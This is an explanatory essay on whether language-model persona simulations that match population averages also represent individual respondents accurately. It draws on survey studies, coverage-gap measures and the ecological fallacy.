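# Aggregate accuracy and individual error in persona simulations

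## What persona simulations claim about groups and about individuals

In persona simulation, a language model answers questions as a person described to it in a text called the persona. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers and companies use persona simulations to test survey questions, forecast elections, estimate demand for products and rehearse experiments, largely because a simulated respondent costs far less than a human one. Some now propose that simulated people take part in votes and deliberations on behalf of real ones.

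The usual evidence that persona simulations work is that the simulated average or vote share is close to the real figure. This is evidence about the population as a whole. It doesn't show whether any simulated person answers like the real person, which most published tests don't measure.

### How a simulation runs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, describe a typical persona simulation. The prompt starts with an instruction to stay objective and reflect the persona's attributes faithfully, followed by the persona and a multiple-choice question. The model then picks one of the options. To simulate US presidential elections, they sampled 1,000 personas per state from census data, asked the model the question once for each persona, and pooled the answers to calculate each candidate's support in each state.

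The simplest personas in this experiment held a few census facts such as age, sex, race and state. One of the fuller ones, with details filled in by a language model, describes a fictional 27-year-old Chinese American data analyst in Manhattan who earns $185,000, plays basketball and taps his feet when he concentrates. Adding model-written detail made the results worse. As its share grew, the simulated electorate drifted left, until Democrats won every state in one simulation of the 2024 election.

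Other researchers base each persona on a real person's record, so they can check whether the simulated respondent's answers match that person's.

### Whom a simulated respondent stands for

A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents, usually built from demographic descriptions, that replaces a human sample. Anyone who uses one is claiming that the set as a whole answers as the population would. The individual respondents don't need to match real people, so inventing them is not in itself a defect.

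A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's own data and meant to answer as that person would, so using one makes a claim about an individual. A twin that answers like a different participant is inaccurate, even if the average across all the twins is exact. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected two-hour interviews, survey answers and choices in economic games from 1,052 US adults. In the revised version of the study, they gave each person's material to the model Claude Opus 5.5 and scored its output against that person's withheld answers.

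A digital representative is a simulated person whose output enters a group decision, such as a vote, on the real person's behalf. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports a study that used more than 50,000 AI voting personas to estimate how people who abstained would have voted, across 363 scenarios of national elections and participatory budgeting (in which residents vote on local spending projects). In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) proposes personalised twins as intermediaries for citizens, and argues that an agent must represent a particular citizen's preferences well enough before it can extend that citizen's participation. His own test used volunteers' choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. He measured how well each person's choices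 could be predicted separately from how well the group's preferences could be.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses data from groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question, a mediating language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The digital representative wrote the criticism in a participant's place. Jarrett and colleagues list "individual fidelity" among the requirements of representation, but they reject exact imitation as the way to judge it. They define a representative as good if the procedure gives the participants the same expected payoffs as it would with the real person's words.

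One argument for this definition is that word-by-word similarity is both too strict, because much of what a person writes is style that the mediator can ignore, and too lax, because a small departure in substance can grow as the exchange goes on. But the definition also allows any misstatement of a person's view that does not change the payoffs. Someone who thinks a citizen is owed an accurate statement of her position, whether she wins or loses, will want a stricter definition. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulating decisions and do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

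### Three levels of fidelity

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, provide the vocabulary for keeping these claims apart. They treat a person's answer to a question as the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, plus the person's deviation from it. They then ask three things of a simulation, each more demanding than the last:

- Item-mean fidelity: the average prediction for each question matches the average human answer.
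- Distributional fidelity: the predictions also spread around that average as the human answers do, with the same shape.
- Individual fidelity: each person's predicted deviation also matches that same person's actual deviation.

Suppose four people answer a question with 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale. A model that predicts 50 for all of them gets the item mean right but the distribution and every individual answer wrong. A model that predicts 20, 40, 60 and 80 gets both the mean and the distribution right. Its individual fidelity depends on which person it assigns each number to, because shuffling the predictions among the four people changes neither the mean nor the distribution.

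Ahn and colleagues point out that a researcher estimating a population average needs accuracy only at the first level. A researcher who wants to know how common each answer is needs it at the second. A digital twin is claimed to be accurate at the third.

### Where the aggregate standard came from

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) began the practice of judging a simulation by how well it matches groups of people. It introduced silicon sampling, using GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and proposed "algorithmic fidelity" as the standard for assessing it. Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which patterns of relationship between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in the model mirror those in a range of human sub-populations. The paper adds that this "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

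The method shows why the claim was about groups. GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose authors are not a fair sample of voters, so its unprompted answers would be skewed. Argyle and colleagues corrected for this by taking backstories from respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey of US voters. With V for the vote and B for the backstory, the estimate is

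P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories.

The survey supplies P(B), how common each backstory is, and GPT-3 supplies P(V | B), how people with that backstory tend to vote. The formula has no term for an individual, so the model gives two respondents with identical backstories the same probabilities, even if one voted for Trump and the other for Clinton.

In the vote study, each backstory stated up to ten facts, including race, gender, age, ideology, party identification and church attendance. It ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and Argyle and colleagues recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete it with each candidate's name. They compared the average probability with the survey's vote share. They also counted any probability above 0.50 for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote and checked how often this matched the corresponding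 respondent's reported vote.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Agreement with matched respondents | Agreement, pure independents only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

So there was some individual evidence in this work from the start, and for the whole sample it looks strong. Most of it comes from people whose backstory nearly gives the answer away. Strong partisans agreed with their simulated counterparts 97% of the time in all three elections, which is unsurprising when the prompt includes the party. For pure independents, who lean to neither party, agreement in 2020 was about what a coin toss would give. (Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists find this group especially hard to predict anyway.)

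The table also shows that the share is most accurate in 2012, when agreement across matched respondents is lowest, and least accurate in 2020, when agreement is highest. Three elections are far too few to establish a trend, and the share averages probabilities while the agreement figure counts votes after rounding. Still, the two columns clearly measure different things.

The other two studies covered only groups. In one, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and readers judged 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human lists to be written by people. In the other, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues compared how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the simulated and the human data, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect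 association). The average difference was −0.026. They wrote that they "do not evaluate correspondence at the individual level" in this study. Because the model draws each answer at random from a set of likely ones, they expected the overall distribution to match in a large sample, but not each respondent's answer.

Later papers that used the standard did not always make this restriction as clear. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) adopts algorithmic fidelity as a validity concept for simulated survey data and repeats the definition in terms of sub-populations. But it adds that high fidelity suggests the model's beliefs "will generalize to real humans", which can refer to humans as a group or as individuals.

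### From the total to its members

The slip between those two readings can be set out as an argument:

1. The simulated population matches the real one.
2. A population can match only if its members do.
3. So the simulated members match the real ones.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is often true. The second premise is false, because individual errors can cancel out in a total. The argument relies on this second premise without stating it, and hardly anyone would defend the premise in print.

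If every simulated person in a representative sample is right, the total must be right. Some developers describe their aim this way. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) presents a system from Semilattice, a company that builds audience simulations for customers, as a step toward "drawing aggregate insight from faithfully simulated individuals". A reader who then sees a good total will naturally infer that the individuals are right too, but that doesn't follow. If the total is wrong, however, either some of the simulated people are wrong or the sample is unrepresentative.

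The format of the data makes this mistake easier to make. A silicon sample built from survey respondents has one row for each of them and an answer in every column, so it looks exactly like a survey file. The total in a human survey is trustworthy because the rows are people's own answers. In a simulation, someone has checked the total but not the rows, and readers trust the rows because they trust the total.

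A close match between simulated and real totals over thousands of answers doesn't show that a simulation is accurate about individuals, even if the match seems too good to be luck. Accurate individuals would explain it, but so would a model that has learned from its training text how the average person, or the average Republican, answers. Distinguishing between these explanations requires answers from the same people the simulation imitates, which are expensive to collect. Election results and published survey averages are free, whereas Park and colleagues had to recruit and interview more than a thousand people and then bring them back two weeks later to see how consistent their own answers were.

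### How often researchers test individuals

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers from 2023 onwards that propose, deploy or test language models as stand-ins for human respondents. Sixteen are critical of the practice, and nine are favourable but contain no experiments. The remaining 52 are empirical papers that favour it. They classified each of these 52 by the most demanding comparison with human answers that it reports. This was item-mean fidelity in 35 papers and distributional fidelity in 11. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

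These counts include tests on which some simulations did badly. In one of the eleven distributional papers, a replication of psychology experiments, the standard deviations of the simulated answers were smaller than in the human studies, by 44.8% for GPT-4 and 51.8% for Claude.

To code a paper as testing individuals, Ahn and colleagues required several answers per participant. The vote study by Argyle and colleagues has only one vote per person, so it falls among the 35 despite its matched comparison. The 16 critical papers received no fidelity code, although they include a large study by Peng and colleagues that compared digital twins with the people behind them. The six papers coded at the individual level are therefore an undercount of all individual tests. The pool is also not a census of the field, since Ahn and colleagues added several papers by hand after the structured search. And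 testing averages is appropriate when a paper's claim is about averages. Still, among the papers most favourable to simulated respondents, 46 of 52 report no comparison that would meet the coding rule for a claim about particular people.

According to Ahn and colleagues, even these six studies do not report how well one would score by predicting the average answer for every participant, so a high score might depend little on anything the model had learned about the person. Ahn and colleagues coded the study by Park and colleagues from its first version, from 2024. The revised version does report a benchmark of this kind, which is the accuracy of predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone.

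## How a simulated population can match every total and contain the wrong people

Take a yes/no question, and suppose each of n real people has one simulated counterpart. The counterpart can be wrong in two ways. It can answer yes for someone who says no (a false yes), or no for someone who says yes (a false no). Each false yes adds one to the simulated count of yes answers and each false no takes one away, so

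error in the share = (false yes − false no) / n

individual error = (false yes + false no) / n.

The simulated share of yes answers is exact whenever there are as many false yeses as false noes, whether there are two of each or two thousand.

Other fields have long distinguished individual error from aggregate error. Survey statisticians sometimes interview the same people twice to see how reliable the answers are. Their gross difference rate counts every answer that changed, while in the net difference rate changes in opposite directions offset each other (Ghosh, 2011, *Reinterview*). In machine learning, quantification means estimating what fraction of items falls into each class, such as the fraction of tweets about a candidate that are favourable. Researchers in that field no longer assume that classifying items well is enough to estimate these fractions well. Sebastiani (2018) notes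 in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* that accuracy on single items depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while accuracy of the estimated fraction depends on the difference between them.

### One hundred voters

Suppose 52 of 100 voters say yes. The table gives some of the ways a simulation could do.

| False yes | False no | Simulated yes share | Voters simulated correctly |
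| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 52% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 52% | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 52% | 50% |
| 48 | 48 | 52% | 4% |
| 0 | 4 | 48% | 96% |

With 48 errors of each kind, the simulation turns all 48 no voters into yes voters and 48 of the 52 yes voters into no voters. It is right about four people, but its yes share is still exactly 52%. Accuracy can't fall further while the share matches, because there are no more no voters to turn into false yeses. A simulation that matches the share can therefore have any individual accuracy from 4% to 100%, in steps of two points because the errors come in pairs. The simulation with four false noes and no false yeses is right about 96 people but misses the share by four points.

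A simulation based only on the vote share could match it by assigning 52 yes answers and 48 no answers to the 100 people at random. Each real yes voter would then have a 52% chance of getting a yes, and each real no voter a 48% chance of getting a no, so the expected accuracy is 0.52² + 0.48², or about 50%. Most random assignments would be between 40% and 60% accurate. Roughly 9 × 10²⁸ different assignments match the share exactly, and only one of them is correct for every person.

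The range of possible individual accuracy is narrower for lopsided questions. If 90 of 100 people say yes and the simulation also produces 90 yes answers, it can get at most ten yes answers and ten no answers wrong, so at least 80% of its answers are right. Assigning the same answers at random would get 82% right on average, so accuracy near that level isn't evidence that the simulation captures individuals.

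A match on one question also doesn't guarantee a match on the next. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) describes a classifier that makes mistakes in both directions and still counts 1,000 positive cases, the true number, but warns that counting this way is flawed for any imperfect classifier. Whether the errors cancel depends on how the population splits. If a simulation gets 12 of 48 no voters and 12 of 52 yes voters wrong, the errors cancel and the yes share is correct at 52%. At the same error rates, an electorate with 70 yes voters and 30 no voters produces about 8 false yeses and 16 false noes, so the simulated yes share is 61% instead of 70%.

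### Shuffling the answers

For any kind of question, randomly reassigning the simulated answers among the simulated people leaves the average and the distribution unchanged, as with the four people on the 100-point scale. Every measure of distance between the simulated and human distributions also stays the same. A larger sample or a more refined measure of distance doesn't help detect the reassignment, because none of these calculations uses information about who gave which answer.

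Breaking the total down by age or party reveals some individual errors. If answers were shuffled between Republicans and Democrats, the party shares would be wrong. But shuffling answers among Republicans leaves every party share unchanged, and shuffling them within any other group of more than one person, however narrow, leaves that group's shares unchanged too.

In practice the groups are often quite wide. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, built panels of 500 simulated respondents, each described by four demographic facts, and each panel had only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. The model can't distinguish respondents who share a prompt.

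Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, then compared panels of simulated respondents with direct estimates from the same model. The survey questions allowed several answers (for example, which of these events happened to you last year). In one condition, each simulated respondent picked the options that applied. In the other, Doudkin asked the model what percentage of the population would pick each option. Over nine pairings of a model with a survey question, the direct estimates missed the published figures by 6.27 percentage points on average, and the panels missed them by 12.39. The direct estimate was closer in all nine pairings.

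Asking directly isn't always best. When each simulated respondent instead gave a probability for every option, the average error was 5.34 points (after an adjustment for the question that capped the number of choices), although the direct estimate was closer in five of the nine pairings. The published tables may also have been in the models' training data. On three narrow demographic groups whose figures nobody had published, neither the panels nor the direct estimate did better than repeating the national result. Still, if a model can get close to a population's figures without simulating anybody, a close match doesn't show that a simulation of people has worked.

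### The best guess for each person and the best estimate for the group

When a persona can't tell certain people apart, improving either the simulation's individual predictions for them or its total can make the other less accurate. The total may therefore not be even a rough guide to individual accuracy.

Suppose 100 people share the same persona and 70 of them would say yes. Nothing in the prompt separates the 70 from the 30. Let q be the fraction of them that the simulation answers yes for. The simulated share is then q, and the expected fraction of people it gets right is

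0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

Suppose 70% of people give the majority answer to a question, and a simulation gives each person that answer with probability q. Individual accuracy is highest when q = 1. The simulation is then right for 70% of people, and no policy can do better without more information about them, but it puts the majority share at 100%, which is 30 points too high. Setting q to 0.7 corrects the share but lowers individual accuracy by 12 points, to 58%.

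Someone who wants the best prediction for each person should use a different output from the same model than someone who wants the best estimate for the group. Argyle and colleagues in effect used both outputs from GPT-3, averaging its probabilities to get vote shares and rounding them for the matched comparison.

The conflict between matching the share and predicting each person correctly arises from what the persona leaves out. If the prompt contained a fact that separated the 70 from the 30, a model that used it well could get both the individuals and the share right. Digital twins built from long interviews are appealing because they may include such facts. A persona built from a handful of census facts omits most of what distinguishes people who look alike on paper, so the conflict is nearly as large as it can be.

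A simulation that gives everyone their group's majority answer can match the overall total while getting each group wrong. For example, one group of 100 might have 70 yes voters and 30 no voters, and a second group of 100 might have 30 yes voters and 70 no voters. The simulation assigns yes to everyone in the first group and no to everyone in the second, so its total of 100 yeses out of 200 is exactly right. However, it is right about only 70% of the people, and its yes share is off by 30 points in each group.

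Current models seem to lean toward the typical answer, possibly because of how developers train them. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the attributes of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the output with each respondent's own answers to 15 attitude questions. They also estimated the typical answer for each profile, defined as the average answer of people with those attributes. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with this typical answer (0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini) than real people's answers did (0.44).

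The models' answers had correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Real answers correlate 0.44 with the typical answer, so a simulation that always gave the typical answer would have scored about 0.44, higher than the models did. Asking the same persona again also does little to reproduce the natural spread of answers, because the variation between runs was 12% of the variation among real people that their attributes leave unexplained.

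### From one question to a whole questionnaire

A simulated population can match the totals for every question and still combine answers in ways that don't occur in the real population. Suppose half of a population wants both higher taxes and more public spending, and the other half wants neither. A simulation can correctly show 50% support for each policy but include people who want higher taxes without more spending. Shuffling the tax and spending columns of real data separately has this effect, because it preserves the distribution of answers to each question but removes the relationship between them.

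Researchers have therefore started to compare correlations between questions too. This is harder than matching the distribution of answers to each question, and models that do decently on single questions often do badly on it. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 respondents of a survey in Singapore, thirty times each. The averages were moderately close, but when they mapped which answers tend to occur together, the simulated map bore little resemblance to the human one. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, used the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans to compute the association between every pair of 17 genres. The simulated data badly distorted the structure of these associations, though the totals were off too, since the simulated people liked too many genres.

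Improving the distributions doesn't necessarily improve the correlations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small language model answer like particular groups, such as Germans or conservatives. It used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, religious and political values. One method described the group in the prompt, and the other used versions of the model trained further on Reddit posts from members of the group. The trained versions came closer to the human distributions, but prompting did slightly better on the correlations. Neither method came close to the human pattern of correlations.

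How much we can learn about individuals from a good correlation score depends on how it is computed. Williams and colleagues averaged each group's answers and correlated the questions across the ten groups. Their score therefore measures differences between groups, and the same correlations needn't hold among the people within them. Shuffling each question's answers within groups would leave the score unchanged. Argyle and colleagues, who used eleven survey answers to predict a twelfth, computed the associations across individual respondents, so shuffling each column separately would have ruined their result.

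Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, prove that shuffling each question's answers within a group leaves the score unchanged, because the score uses only the group's average on each question and the shuffle doesn't change those averages. This holds for human data too. If each question's answers are shuffled among real respondents in the same group, the resulting population scores a perfect 1 against the original, even if it now includes people who believe in heaven but not in God.

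Correlations across individual people are better evidence, but they cover only two questions at a time. For example, eight real people might answer three yes/no questions, with each of the eight possible combinations of answers occurring once. In a simulation of them, two people might say no to everything while the other six say yes to exactly two questions, with each pair of questions occurring twice. In both populations, every question gets four yeses, and for any two questions, each of the four combinations of answers occurs twice. The distribution of answers to each question and every pairwise correlation are therefore the same, but the four real people who said yes to only one question or to all three have no counterpart in the simulation.

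### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko compared complete sets of answers to find out whether this happens with real models. They treat each respondent as a point defined by answers to 100 questions. The distance between two respondents is the average of their distances on each question. On an ordered scale, the distance for a question is the gap between the two answers as a fraction of the scale. For unordered options, it is 0 if the answers agree and 1 if they don't.

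For every human respondent, they find the nearest simulated one and record the distance. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that only the worst-covered 5% of people exceed. (The maximum would depend too much on a few outliers.) This number means little by itself, since it depends on the questions and the sample size, so they divide it by the same quantity among the humans:

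respondent coverage gap = d₉₅(human → nearest simulated) / d₉₅(human → nearest other human).

A value of 1 means the simulated population covers the real one as well as another human sample of the same size would. A value above 1 means some real people are farther from their nearest simulated respondent than they would be from the nearest person in such a sample.

The second measure runs in the opposite direction:

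off-support ratio = d₉₅(simulated → nearest human) / d₉₅(human → nearest other human).

If this measure is above 1, some simulated respondents are unlike anybody in the human sample. If it is below 1 while the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated respondents cluster around common types of people and leave the rest uncovered, a pattern Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

Kumagae and Kaneko used data from 2,594 US respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS) and 5,453 to the 2024 wave of the ANES, with 100 questions drawn from each survey. They sorted these respondents into overlapping groups defined by up to eight attributes, such as women aged 30 to 39. They kept only groups with at least 100 human members, which left 730 groups in the WVS and 603 in the ANES. Each of six models then simulated 100 respondents per group. The model answered one question at a time and was given up to three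 of the same simulated respondent's earlier answers.

Three other populations were built without a language model. *Marginals* draws each answer independently from the human distribution for that question, so it matches the totals but does not reproduce how answers go together. *Copula* also reproduces the dependence between pairs of questions. *LCA* (latent class analysis) models the group as a mixture of two types of people and draws answers from each type's own distributions.

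| Population | Coverage gap, WVS | Coverage gap, ANES | Gap after calibration, WVS | Gap after calibration, ANES | Off-support ratio, WVS | Off-support ratio, ANES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.370 | 1.150 | 1.232 | 0.994 | 1.173 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.353 | 1.126 | 1.178 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 | 1.145 | 1.217 | 0.992 | 1.213 |
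| gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.332 | 1.137 | 1.194 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 | 1.140 | 1.202 | 1.013 | 1.144 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.277 | 1.147 | 1.198 | 0.722 | 0.853 |
| Marginals | 1.158 | 1.250 | – | – | 0.989 | 1.078 |
| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 | – | – | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| LCA | 1.105 | 1.143 | – | – | 0.959 | 0.950 |

As a check, Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated sample with a separate sample of humans, in groups large enough to allow it, and got coverage gaps of 1.001 and 1.000. Every model did worse than the human sample and worse than Marginals, which doesn't account for the fact that people who believe in God tend to believe in heaven.

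That comparison alone doesn't show much about whether a simulation can match the totals and still contain the wrong people, because the models' totals were wrong too. Their answer distributions were much further from the human ones than those of Marginals, and this must account for some of the coverage gap. For the calibrated figures, which are more relevant, Kumagae and Kaneko changed just enough of the simulated answers, question by question within each group, to match the human distributions. All six coverage gaps fell, to between 1.126 and 1.150 on the WVS and between 1.178 and 1.232 on the ANES.

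Calibration guarantees correct totals, but the models still leave people uncovered. They now do better than Marginals, so they evidently capture some of the relationships between answers, but they do worse than Copula and LCA on both surveys. On the WVS, the calibrated models matched the human distribution of answers on single questions more closely than any of the three statistical baselines, so a researcher who looked only at those distributions would have ranked the models first.

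This researcher wouldn't have discovered the mistake by using the correlation score of Williams and colleagues. Marginals scores 0.994 on the WVS, almost the same as the 0.995 that two random halves of the human data score against each other.

The models fail in different ways. Gemma, Gemini and Llama show contraction on both surveys. On the ANES, the other three produce respondents unlike anyone in the human sample. Suchecki and Florès report something similar to contraction in Europe, using a different measure. They estimated how many independent dimensions are needed to describe the variation in answers to their 15 questions, and found nearly ten for the humans and about five for the two models they tested.

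Kumagae and Kaneko tried other settings and larger models on a subset of the groups, but none brought a model's coverage gap below that of Copula. Showing the models all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of at most three, lowered the gap for every model on both surveys. In two of the twelve cases, the gap fell clearly below that of Marginals. The larger models gpt-5.4 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview had slightly smaller gaps than Marginals on the ANES, but they also showed more contraction than the cheaper models in their families. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, made almost no difference.

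Generating more people helps any simulated population because more points leave fewer holes. But with 10,000 simulated respondents per group on the WVS, or 100 for each human, three of the models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while Marginals had almost reached 1.

### How far the coverage result goes

The comparison with the statistical baselines favors the baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same human respondents they used for scoring. They describe the baselines as reference points, not competitors. When they repeated the test in the larger groups with baselines fitted to 100 other people, the models still did worse, except that Llama and Marginals were practically level on the ANES (1.273 and 1.272). But even those baselines had real answers from 100 people in the same group, while a model had a few attributes in a prompt. Someone who can't run a human survey can't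 fit Copula, so its lower score is no reason for them to prefer it. The comparison with another human sample doesn't have this problem, and the models clearly fail it.

Missing answers account for a little of the gap, because human respondents skip questions and simulated ones rarely do. When Kumagae and Kaneko gave the simulated respondents the same pattern of blanks as the human ones, the gaps on the ANES shrank by 0.03 to 0.05, and all six models stayed above Marginals.

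The choice of the 95th percentile matters more. At the median, which describes a person with typical coverage, the three models that show contraction mostly do better than Marginals. They cover people far from the common types poorly. Whether that is a serious fault depends on what the simulation is for.

The study also covers only US residents and two surveys, with fairly plain prompts. Kumagae and Kaneko didn't test backstories, models trained on survey data, or personas built from long interviews, like those of Park and colleagues, which contain much more information about each person.

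Even a coverage gap of 1 would not show that any simulated person is faithful to a real one, because the measure finds the nearest simulated respondent for each human, whoever that respondent is supposed to be. The earlier shuffle moved single answers between people, but one can also shuffle whole rows, giving each simulated person's complete set of answers to someone else in the same group. This preserves every distribution, correlation and complete set of answers, so the coverage gap and the off-support ratio don't change. Both measures test whether the right kinds of people are present in the population, and they would not detect a digital twin that held the opinions of its human's neighbour. The separate human sample could therefore score 1.001 and 1.000 even though it consisted entirely of other people.

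## Why correlations across groups say little about the people within them

Many evaluations of persona simulations report correlations between group averages, known as ecological correlations. For example, they compute the average simulated answer and the average human answer for each country, then report how strongly the two correlate across countries. Social scientists had relied on ecological correlations for decades to study voting, crime and disease before W. S. Robinson showed in 1950 how badly they can misrepresent individuals.

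### Robinson's census figures

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson used 1930 US census counts of people aged ten and over who could not read or write. About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people, and 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born. Robinson correlated illiteracy with race and with foreign birth across individuals, across the 48 states, and across the census's nine regions. He used each person's own characteristics for the individual correlations and percentages for the state and regional ones, such as the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate.

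| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Regions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The correlation between race and illiteracy across regions has the same sign as the correlation among individuals but is almost five times as large. For foreign birth, the regional correlation has the opposite sign, because immigrants were more often illiterate than native-born people but had settled mostly in parts of the country where illiteracy was low.

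Robinson explains that the two kinds of correlation use different numbers from the same table. New England had 6,702,000 residents aged ten and over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. The ecological correlation uses only these totals from New England. The individual correlation also depends on how many people were both Black and illiterate, which was 4,000. That number could have been anywhere from zero to 76,000 without changing the totals. Reassigning illiteracy at random among New England's residents would change the individual correlation but not the ecological one, just as shuffling simulated answers within a group leaves the group's average unchanged.

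Robinson observed that researchers who used ecological correlations mostly wanted to know about individuals, and turned to group data because they had no other data. They substituted group correlations for individual ones "tacitly rather than explicitly". He concluded that this substitution was never valid in practice.

He was not the first to notice the problem. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes an article by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that cites a 1939 warning by E. L. Thorndike and credits Selvin with coining the term "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

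### The ecological fallacy and its neighbours

The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among groups. For example, someone might see that states with more immigrants have less illiteracy and wrongly conclude from this that immigrants are less likely to be illiterate. The fallacy involves at least two variables, because it concerns the relation between them, and several groups to compare.

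The fallacy of division is assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each part. For example, someone might hear that an electorate is evenly divided and conclude that each voter is undecided. It is the same fallacy to infer that simulated people are accurate because their overall vote share is accurate. This fallacy needs only one group and one property, whereas an ecological fallacy starts from a correlation across groups. An example is inferring that simulated people track real people because simulated country averages track real country averages.

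Some definitions blur the two. One describes the ecological fallacy as assuming that members of a group have the characteristics of the group as a whole. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, call this "too vague to be meaningful", and their complaint seems fair. Taken literally, the definition describes a mistake nobody makes, such as thinking that each resident of a state with 4% illiteracy is 4% illiterate. It also gives no way to tell when a relation among groups will mislead.

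Gnaldi and colleagues offer an exact condition instead. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how men and women differ in turnout from the results of many polling stations. A regression on those results gives unbiased estimates only if turnout among men, and turnout among women, is uncorrelated with the proportion of men at the station. They illustrate a violation with two stations:

| | Station 1 | Station 2 |
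| --- | --- | --- |
| Men as a share of the electorate | 20% | 60% |
| Overall turnout | 70% | 40% |
| Turnout among men | 75% | 50% |
| Turnout among women | 69% | 25% |

Men vote at a higher rate than women at both stations, but the station with more men has lower turnout. Comparing only the two stations' overall turnout would therefore wrongly suggest that men vote less.

This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables reverses after controlling for a third. *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) treats the two problems as closely related because both come from leaving out a variable that matters. But in Simpson's paradox, both the original and the reversed association are among individuals. For example, men might vote more than women at each station but less than women in the city as a whole. That doesn't happen in the table. Men vote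 more than women at each station and, if the two stations are equally large, also overall (56% of men and 54% of women), so only the comparison of station averages is misleading.

### When group data do identify individuals

Gnaldi and colleagues remark that statisticians now understand better when inference from groups to individuals fails, so few would ban it altogether, as Robinson wanted to. Two articles from 1953 set out the main options for making such inferences. Leo Goodman's relies on a strong assumption, while Duncan and Davis's makes no assumption and usually gives a range instead of a single number.

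Goodman's constancy assumption is that people of a given kind behave the same way wherever they live. Cho and Manski give an example with two precincts. Black voters are 30% of the first, where 60% of the vote is Democratic, and 44.9% of the second, where 51.3% is. If b is the Democratic share among Black voters and w the share among white voters, and both are the same in each precinct, then

0.300b + 0.700w = 0.600

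0.449b + 0.551w = 0.513.

The only solution is b = 0.19 and w = 0.78. Suppose instead that Black and white voters in the same precinct vote alike. Then 60% of Black voters in the first precinct and 51% in the second chose the Democrat. Both answers fit the election results perfectly, so we can't use those results to choose between them. Goodman wanted to make clear how much one has to assume for the method to work, and he did not recommend it for general use.

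The assumption can fail badly with real voters. George Wallace ran for US president in 1968 on a segregationist platform, and in North Carolina he did best in counties with many Black residents. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) points out that a naive reading would suggest that Black voters supported him. In an academic survey of the former Confederate states, 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for him. White voters supported Wallace more strongly where they had more Black neighbours, so their behaviour wasn't constant across counties. *Modelling sources of ecological fallacy within a revised Brown and Payne* (Forcina, 2018) describes a similar case with religion and suicide. Areas with more Protestants had more suicides, which suggested that Protestants were more prone to suicide, but the extra deaths were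 among Catholics living in mostly Protestant areas.

Kuriwaki and McCartan show that a weaker assumption is enough. Behaviour can differ between areas, as long as it doesn't vary with the mix of people among areas with similar measured characteristics, such as income or region. They also tested several methods on data where the true individual figures are known. All the methods tended to overestimate how differently racial groups vote and underestimate how many people split their vote between parties.

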